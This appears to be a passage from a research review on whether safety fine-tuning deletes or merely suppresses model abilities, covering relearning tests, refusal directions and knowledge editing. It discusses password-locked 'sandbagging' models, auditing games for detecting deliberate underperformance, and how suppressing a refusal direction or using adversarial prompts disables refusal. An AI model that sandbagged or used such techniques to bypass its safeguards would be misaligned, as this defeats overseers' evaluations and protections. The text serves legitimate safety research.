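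### Relearning and the theory of adaptation speed

Relearning tests are based on the intuition that unblocking a hidden ability should be quicker than rebuilding a deleted one. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues gave an early theoretical argument of this kind in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019). They considered a model with a separate module for each causal mechanism, which has to adapt after some of the mechanisms change. If a module was learned correctly, has the right causes as inputs, and describes a mechanism that did not change, its parameters are already optimal, so the expected gradient on them is zero. Only the modules for changed mechanisms need training.

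Their main example has a cause A and an effect B, each with N possible values. If only the distribution of A changes, a model with the right causal direction has to re-estimate N − 1 numbers, while one with the direction reversed has to re-estimate N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 versus 99. In their simulations, the correct model adapted faster, and the gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples. Both models eventually performed equally well, so a relearning test that measures performance only at the end of training can miss the difference.

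Counting parameters turned out to be an unreliable guide to speed. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that standard guarantees for gradient descent usually don't depend on how many parameters have to change. For the models with N-valued variables, the expected error after t steps is at most

(δ/c + cB²) / (2√t)

δ is the squared distance from the starting parameters to the nearest solution, B limits the size of the gradients, and c sets the learning rate. When the distribution of the cause changes, δ is at least N times larger for the model with the wrong direction, which agrees with Bengio and colleagues. When the mechanism of the effect changed in one set of simulations with 20-valued variables, the wrong model started closer to its solution and learned faster, even though it had two mechanisms to update and the correct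 model had only one. With sparser starting distributions, neither model had a consistent advantage.

A fast return therefore means that the model's weights are close to weights that produce the ability. It doesn't reveal how many mechanisms changed or which ones. The toy model makes this plain if we write it as

Y = 2 − aT − wT

where a is the reduction in the answer signal and w the strength of refusal. The added-refusal, altered-answer and mixed models divide a total of 3 between a and w in different ways. The output depends only on that total, and gradient descent changes a and w by equal amounts, so all three models relearn at exactly the same speed. For a complex skill the test is more informative, because rebuilding the skill should take far more training than removing a simple block.

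Even then, how fast a model learns depends on more than whether it still has the ability. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a model whose rewards had depended on their own outputs with paired copies whose rewards had not. The first group later learned a test task faster, including answers that had never earned a reward. It initially gave two of these answers a lower probability than the second group did, by 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points, but after four updates it gave them a higher one, by 9.66 and 12.21 points. The first group had no stored answer to recover, but had become better at learning this kind of task.

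Slow relearning may mean that a model has become hard to train on a subject, even if no knowledge was deleted. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch on text after filtering out the documents with the most medical content. They also interrupted some models' training at regular intervals to make them worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. A model with the added suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Neither had received ordinary training on the removed documents, so the difference cannot measure how much of those documents' content each had kept.

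A model can also relearn an ability faster when only parts of it remain. When Plantinga and colleagues retrained their models on German, those trained on German early on reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8 percent fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Swapping layers between models reduced this advantage most when the swapped layers were the earliest, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. The models seem to have kept useful ways of processing German audio, which is much less than a hidden ability to transcribe it.

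### Abilities planted on purpose

Researchers can check how well the tests work on models whose original abilities they know. Jain and colleagues did this in three settings. In the first, they used Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, to build a model that counted the letter *a* in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the second, they trained a model with about 3 million parameters on several tasks, including counting letters, using strings from an artificial grammar, and then fine-tuned it in the same way. The third used language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

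In some of the fine-tuning data for the grammar models, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding 1. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this a *wrapper*. If f is the old capability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). They call a capability *strongly relevant* to the new task if some g makes g(f(x)) correct on the whole task, and *weakly relevant* if g(f(x)) can be made correct only on examples like those in the fine-tuning data. Counting *a* is weakly relevant here, since adding 1 gives the wrong answer for any string that doesn't have exactly one more *b* than *a*.

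The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on how relevant the model's existing abilities were. When 30 percent of the counting examples in pretraining had involved *b*, the model already had a suitable ability, which fine-tuning mostly strengthened. When the share was 0.1 percent and the coincidence was common, accuracy at counting *a* collapsed, and the model appeared to have lost the old ability. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought it back and made the model worse at counting *b*. This worked in models fine-tuned at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. Probes could also usually read the count of *a*. They did noticeably worse only when the ability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was ten times higher.

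Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task, which they call *reverse fine-tuning*. Strongly relevant abilities returned within 100 to 1,000 steps and weakly relevant ones within about 3,000. As a control, they took a model that had only learned to count *b* and taught it to count *a*. It needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the case for a wrapper in the weakly relevant models depends heavily on the pruning result. In another experiment, they trained models to give wrong counts, and the correct counts still came back faster than the controls learned them.

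In the compiled models, retraining at a learning rate of 0.0001 revived the original counting ability after fine-tuning at 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore destroy a mechanism if the changes are large enough, and the claim that fine-tuning only adds wrappers is too strong in general. Jain and colleagues limit their conclusions to learning rates well below those of pretraining.

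In the TinyStories experiments, models with 91 million parameters learned to write stories with features such as a plot twist. Jain and colleagues then trained them in several ways to stop writing twists. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with a twist. Most of the treated models still wrote twists more often than the control before retraining began, which gave them a head start. Only the treatment that removed the twist stories and then added the instruction to write a twist to stories that had none avoided this problem. The table gives the percentage of stories that a classifier judged to have a twist after different amounts of retraining.

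| Model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and randomised, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered and randomised, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The treated models were ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by step 3,000. The early figures are less reliable than they look, because nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues give for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement. If so, 44 percent against 31 percent is 7 stories against 5. Their loss measurements are stronger evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the treated models' loss on twist stories dropped to a level the control never reached. Probes also showed that the treated models still represented whether a story had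 a twist, although recognising a twist is only part of being able to write one.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained *password-locked* models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote code like that of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. Using the password shows that the ability is still there, so researchers can check whether other methods find it.

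When the task required a long answer, such as a program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked performance. One program can't teach a model to code, so this result is hard to explain unless the model already had the ability. Recovery on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The number of examples needed for recovery therefore can't be compared across tasks, even when every ability is equally intact.

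Some methods missed abilities that were certainly present. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it finds itself. This worked well when the locked model sometimes answered correctly, but the ability could stay hidden when correct answers were too rare to provide much reward. Models were also harder to unlock if they had been locked from the start of training. In a small artificial task, they needed two to four times as much data as models locked by later fine-tuning.

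More recent work mostly confirms that planted abilities are recoverable. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used a form of activation patching on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered about as much as fine-tuning did. On models that other researchers had released, the method closed 99 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance in one version of Mistral-7B and 94 percent in another, while random directions closed almost none of it. In Gemma-2-9B the method closed only 44 percent. The password restores the other 56 percent, so the ability behind it was not deleted.

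*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes *circuit-broken* models, which are trained so that their internal representations, and not only their outputs, differ when the password is missing. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, the usual methods of steering activations largely fail on such models. A model may therefore still have an ability that the right prompt would bring out, even if an intervention fails to reveal it.

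It is unclear how well these results carry over to abilities that nobody planted. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock may be an unusually simple rule. They also trained the locked models to perform the hidden task especially well, which may make that ability easier to recover than one that safety training happens to suppress.

### Controls for a convincing test

The most important control is a model that never had the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, shows how closely it can match. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and gave copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B three different histories. One copy learned the fact. Another saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together, and a third learned that Myrorak's element was something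 else. All of them then trained on about 3,000 unrelated facts before Zhou retrained them on the original one. The measure of interest was

savings = gain of the copy that learned the fact − gain of the control

where the gain is the rise in the log-odds of the right answer from each copy's own starting point, averaged over several checkpoints in the first 16 updates. The savings came to 0.177 on this scale. That is roughly 0.7 of an update, or 18 percent of the cost of teaching the model a completely new fact. The copy with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice with the question did not explain the result. A real trace of a fact can evidently produce a small effect, and a test without a close control would probably miss it.

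The models should also perform equally well on the facts before retraining. Zhou could not fully achieve this. The copies that had learned the facts still did somewhat better, but the savings remained after a statistical adjustment for the difference. Harsher training made the copies nearly equal, but only by wrecking the model. The threshold for treating two copies as equal should also take into account how much copies with the same history differ. Zhou had set a limit of 0.03 on one measure of the distance between two copies' answers, then found that copies with the same history but different random seeds were 0.04 apart.

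A fair comparison requires retraining each model under settings that suit it, since a learning rate that works well for one may hinder the other, as it did for the control in Jain and colleagues' counting task. To avoid this, Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that brought each model to the target with the least data.

Finally, researchers should test the whole procedure on models whose status they already know, including some with no hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which were made to underperform unless given a password, and another team had to identify which ones underperformed. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also wrongly flagged harmless models with odd habits such as overusing double negatives.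 Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every password-locked model, but it also improved some of the harmless ones. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

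## What does safety fine-tuning change inside a model?

Researchers know what a password lock hides because they installed it, but nobody has that advantage with ordinary safety training. A common guess is that safety training produces something like the added-refusal model, in which a new refusal signal R acts as a switch that blocks the answer without changing the ability to answer.

### Toxic neurons after preference training

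An early test of this idea concerned offensive language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to write less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers. For a prompt x with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

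Here π gives the probabilities under the model being trained, π₀ gives the probabilities under a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the trained model can move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the rejected one.

To find where the toxicity came from, Lee and colleagues wrote each MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

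MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The activation mᵢ of neuron i depends on how well the residual stream x matches the neuron's input weights kᵢ. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector vᵢ by this activation and adds the result to the stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the stream in the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

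DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons kept almost exactly the same weights. Their activations fell because slight changes to many earlier MLP neurons together moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues made another small change to the weights, toxicity rose to 0.458, which shows that the original mechanism still worked.

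Most of the earlier output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the residual stream. They could still contribute to the stream's shift because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation. If the activation is −0.05 and training shifts the neuron's output vector by −d, the neuron adds +0.05d to the stream. Each contribution is tiny, but the network has about 98,000 MLP neurons, so they can add up.

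Lee and colleagues had attributed the drop in toxicity mainly to toxic neurons becoming less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one used in the earlier study.

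| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and only 2.5 percent in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across all MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from the toxic direction, and the others moved towards it.

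The four larger groups contain the neurons that moved away from toxicity, sorted by whether their output vectors point towards toxicity and whether their activations were positive before training. Patching these neurons lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models, but the comparison favours patching because it leaves out all the neurons that moved towards toxicity. Patching also made GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences less accurate, which DPO had not done.

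These results partly support the switch idea. The components that produce toxic text survive, but DPO seems to make thousands of small adjustments rather than add a single switch. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are spread out because DPO penalises departures from the original model. Toxicity is more a tendency than a skill, so the survival of these components is little evidence of whether a model keeps dangerous knowledge.

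### A term that responds to unsafe requests

Refusal is more selective than politeness, since the model has to block some requests and answer others. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of this problem. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, and only the combination determined whether the input was safe. For example, "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe, but "design a bomb" is not. A small transformer first learned to carry out all the tasks. Safety training then taught it to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations.

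Let W be a weight matrix before safety training, ΔW the change from training, and a the activation that enters the layer. Then

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

Jain and colleagues found that ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs and larger for unsafe ones. ΔWa also pointed mostly in directions that Wa could hardly produce. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The layer's equation had gained a term that depends on whether the input is unsafe, much like R = 3T in the added-refusal model.

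A causal test of this replaced ΔW with αΔW and varied α. Raising α from 0 to 1 changed the model's behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made a model with supervised safety training more resistant to adversarial prompts, without harming its answers to safe prompts. When adversarial prompts succeeded, their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the new term stayed small and the refusal mechanism, though still present, was not triggered.

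The artificial task makes a clean result more likely, because every refusal is the same single token. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but in these they compared pretrained models with chat models, so the difference includes what the models learned about following instructions as well as about safety.

### Refusal along a single direction

The best-known evidence for a switch in real chat models comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found a direction in the residual stream that acts much like R. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them refuse harmful ones far less often. Other work from 2024 also supported this. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Wei and others in which safety behaviour depended on about 3 percent of a model's parameters.

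These interventions change the value of R, but they don't show which equation computes it or whether safety training created that equation. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions in models before and after post-training. Base models refuse some requests too. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21 of 100 harmful prompts, but its refusal direction had little in common with the chat model's. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model made it refuse only 8 percent of harmless prompts, whereas adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

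Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Suppressing the refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 98 to 1 percent in the chat model, but only from 99 to 79 percent in the supervised model. Adding the direction made both models refuse every harmless prompt. The direction was therefore enough to cause refusal in both models, but the supervised model still refused most harmful prompts without it. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I can't", which misses other ways of declining.

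Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced refusal through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout the process. The refusal directions before and after post-training had a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 would mean identical directions. Two random directions in the same space would typically score about 0.01, and a stricter baseline that accounts for the shape of the activations gives about 0.07. The base model's direction therefore resembled the post-training one, but only weakly. Over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints in the comparison, the base model's direction stabilized without moving closer to the post-training one.

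The equation for R thus seems to be mostly new, at least in these models. It is not simple, even though R has only one dimension. Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 attention heads to account for 80 percent of the heads' selective effect on the refusal decision in OLMo-3, and attributed 38 percent of what the network writes at that point to MLP blocks.

### Recognising harm and refusing

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, safety training could create the refusal signal and connect it to the model's existing recognition of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in chat models by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Activations clustered by whether the request was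 harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt. At that later position, harmful requests that the model was about to answer were therefore grouped with harmless ones.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the usual answer of "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

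The unchanged "No" is ambiguous because "No" is itself a refusal word, so the refusal direction could keep producing it even if the model's judgement had changed. Replying to a related question on LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues said the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words directly. The switch to "Certainly" avoids this problem, but it has not replicated consistently. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, the harm direction reversed 33 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B. It initially reversed 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but that result did not reproduce in a stricter version with random directions as controls.

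*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives different evidence for the separation, from a multilingual model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in several languages but refuses unevenly across them. The harm signal was clearest at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest at layer 18, and the cosine between the two never exceeded 0.10. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 had an effect that died out before reaching the output, so strengthening the harm signal was not enough to make this model refuse.

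What triggers refusal also varies between models. For 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the other, but only along directions that represent moral content. The table shows the effect of this restricted copy as a share of the effect of copying the full activations.

| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
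|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The harm direction alone transferred 33 percent of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on a fairly narrow harm cue and on much that lies outside the moral directions, while its moral judgements seem to use more of the moral content. But the sample is small, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal in this experiment includes zero. The difference disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions carried 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement.

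Most of this work supports treating harm recognition and refusal as separate variables, but it is less clear how closely they move together during an attack. Zhao and colleagues found that some adversarial prompts suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer, and proposes a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions.

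### Does safety have its own subspace?

If safety training adds a separate mechanism, the weight changes that produce it might also be separate from those for other skills. Developers could then protect those safety changes during later fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested for this separation in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

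They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which each weight matrix had changed most. They did the same for models that they had fine-tuned only on safe responses. Next they trained the aligned and safety-tuned models further, either on mathematics or on harmful responses, and measured how much of this new update Δ lay in the safety directions:

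share kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

P is the projection that keeps only the part of the update in the chosen directions. The share of the update it keeps was about the same for harmful training and mathematics training, and no larger than the share in random directions. If the chosen directions were specific to safety, that share should have been larger for harmful training.

The part of the update in the safety directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part in random directions. But it did so in both kinds of training, making the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is learning.

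A test with mixed data gave the same result. The researchers trained on 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and reduced accuracy less. The updates from harmful training and safety training never overlapped more than other pairs of updates did, although one might expect them to change the same directions with opposite effects. Activations for harmful and helpful prompts also occupied overlapping regions.

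These results are compatible with the single refusal direction, because refusal can pass through one direction in the activations even if thousands of shared weights help to compute it. They are also compatible with the selective term that Jain and colleagues found. In the usual layout of a weight matrix, P restricts the directions a layer writes to but not the inputs that trigger the writing. An update could therefore respond only to unsafe requests and still write to directions the model uses for mathematics.

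The activation result is harder to reconcile with the clear clusters in other studies. One possible explanation is that a single direction can separate two groups even when they share most of their internal variation. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still have a separate, more complicated mechanism. But for these five models, their results do rule out protecting safety simply by blocking changes along the largest directions of the safety update.

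### Early and late layers

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 1B, reports that safety training disrupted mostly features in an early layer, unlike training on mathematics, logical inference or tool use. In its experiments, safety training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, compared with 10 and 20 for mathematics training.

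The method makes these counts much less informative than they seem. For each layer, it found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then pushed the original activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. It flagged directions that switched unusually many features and listed the ten most affected features for each. Each total is therefore ten times the number of flagged directions, which for safety training was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

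A more direct measurement in the same study suggests the opposite. After safety training, the similarity between the old and new feature values was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the features changed more in the late layer, as they did in the other tasks. Only 2 of the 30 early features had descriptions related to safety, and none of the 10 late ones did. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment may have measured the reinforcement of existing refusal behavior more than its creation.

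The study does support the claim that the change was simpler in early layers than in later ones. One direction accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how activations moved at layer 7, compared with 20 percent at layer 22. The other three tasks showed the same pattern less strongly. This could fit with a model that detects harm in fairly early layers and constructs the refusal in later ones, but the experiment did not separate the two steps.

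### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Developers often use supervised training and then preference training or reinforcement learning, so it matters whether these methods change different mechanisms. There is little direct evidence on this. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that interpretability studies rarely compare training objectives.

Reblitz-Richardson tracked three directions that represent moral content across OLMo-3 checkpoints from pretraining through every later stage. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left them almost exactly where they were, with a cosine to the original directions of 0.757 to 0.759. These two stages might have had a larger effect if they had come before the model learned to behave like an assistant. The measurement also covers only moral content,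 which is different from refusal.

In the artificial task, Jain and colleagues could apply different fine-tuning methods to the same starting model. DPO separated safe from unsafe inputs more strongly than supervised training did, and made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. Both methods produced the same basic mechanism, and in this setting the choice between them mostly affected its strength.

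Results from DPO may not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) summarises a study by Zhang and others that found stronger activations, spread over more of the network's connections, after reinforcement learning, but weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO. Reinforcement learning also changes a small share of the weights, but neither finding shows which method makes refusal more robust.

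### How much of the ability stays the same?

The best evidence that safety training leaves abilities alone concerns ordinary factual knowledge. Du and colleagues gave base and chat models true and false statements about cities, numbers and translations. They copied activations from true statements into false ones and mapped which layers and tokens affected the model's verdict. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base and chat models' maps correlated at 0.98 or higher. This somewhat overstates the match, because they set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing. Copying activations from the base model into the chat model also worked almost always, so the chat model could still use the base model's representations. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that training had added new ones.

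Dangerous abilities are harder to assess. A model that produces harmful text once its refusal signal is suppressed must have kept some of the ability. But Arditi and colleagues judged such text with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that detects harmful content, and detailed instructions can look harmful but be wrong. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the quality of the answers with that of the same model's answers before safety training, or from a well-controlled relearning test.

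How separate refusal is from other abilities depends on the model. Suppressing refusal in OLMo-3 lowered its accuracy on moral judgements only slightly, from 75 to 73 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, while suppressing random directions left it at about 75. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the drop to Llama's broader use of moral content in refusing. OLMo-3 is also a weaker test, because it refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in one set, while Llama refused nine out of ten.

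So a switch is a reasonable description of the refusal signal in some chat models, but not of the weights that compute it, which are spread out and partly shared with other skills. In Llama, the signal itself is also hard to separate from moral judgement. These experiments mostly leave open whether dangerous skills survive safety fine-tuning in full.

Most of these studies used open models with between 0.4 and 20 billion parameters, and model size may affect the results. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) tested how well linear probes could distinguish positive from negative emotions in models of different widths. Probes did noticeably worse when the residual stream had fewer than about 2,000 dimensions. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 and Gemma 3 1B has 1,152, so the diffuse changes in those two models may partly reflect their size. This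 evidence is indirect, because the probes tested emotion rather than safety and the models differed in more than width.

Models of similar size can also give different results, as OLMo-3 and Llama do. Models that reason in text before answering may differ too. In small tests on GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that changing the model's written reasoning could shift its decision towards refusing or answering. Such a model's decision depends on text it writes after reading the request, but most of the measurements above stop at the end of the request.

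## Does knowledge editing replace a fact or suppress it?

A single fact is easier to study than a dangerous skill, which is hard to follow through training because nobody can list everything it includes. With a fact, the researcher picks the old answer and the new one, and with the best-known editing methods also knows exactly which weights changed. Two of these methods, ROME and MEMIT, rely on a theory of where models store facts, and much of the evidence for it comes from an experiment called causal tracing.

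### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" makes the model likely to get the answer wrong. The third run keeps the noise but copies in one hidden state from the clean run, at one layer and one token. The effect of that state is

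indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

The researchers then restored states while keeping that token's MLP outputs fixed at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The states in the lowest layers therefore seem to matter because MLP blocks in the middle layers process them. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks detect the subject and add the model's stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result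 to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

### The ROME edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that enters W, and the value is the output Wk. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

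The key k\* is the average activation at the last token of "Space Needle" when different random text comes before it. ROME uses gradient descent to find the value v\*, an output of the block that makes the rest of the network predict "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Without this term, the new value could change everything the block contributes about the Space Needle, because the key identifies only the subject.

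ROME then changes the matrix in one step:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is what the block has to add to its present output to reach the new value. The row vector (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ measures how much an incoming key resembles k\*. C records how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and its inverse discounts the directions that ordinary keys use most. The denominator sets the scale. For any key k, the edited block gives

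W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

For k\*, s is 1 and the output is exactly v\*. A key with s = 0.1 gets a tenth of the same change, and a key with s = 0 gets none.

*Rank-one* means that the added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the result as the old matrix plus a new one, but the edited model contains only their sum, not the old matrix separately. For k\*, the old output Wk\* cancels, so adding a correction is the same operation as replacing the value at this layer and for this key. Whether the old fact survives depends on what the other layers store about the Space Needle and on how the edited layer responds to keys other than k\*.

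### MEMIT

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, look for a matrix that keeps the squared error small on the old associations and the new ones together. Let K₁ hold the new keys, M₁ the new values and W₀ the original matrix. If W₀ was already the best fit to the old associations, subtracting the equation for the old fit from the equation for the combined fit leaves

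Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁

R is the error that the old matrix makes on the new facts. C₀ stands for the old keys, which nobody can recover from a trained model, so MEMIT estimates it from a sample of inputs and multiplies it by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves the old associations better but fits the new ones less closely. ROME forces one key to give exactly the chosen value, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new associations against preserving the old ones. MEMIT assumes that pretraining left W₀ at the best fit, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still repeats this assumption when it presents MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

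In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should have for each new fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about equally. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the questions and 89.7 percent of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent, down from 27.0 percent before the edits. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer to 21.0 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9 percent.

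### Tracing and the choice of layer

If an edit overwrites a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the model stores that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, causal tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

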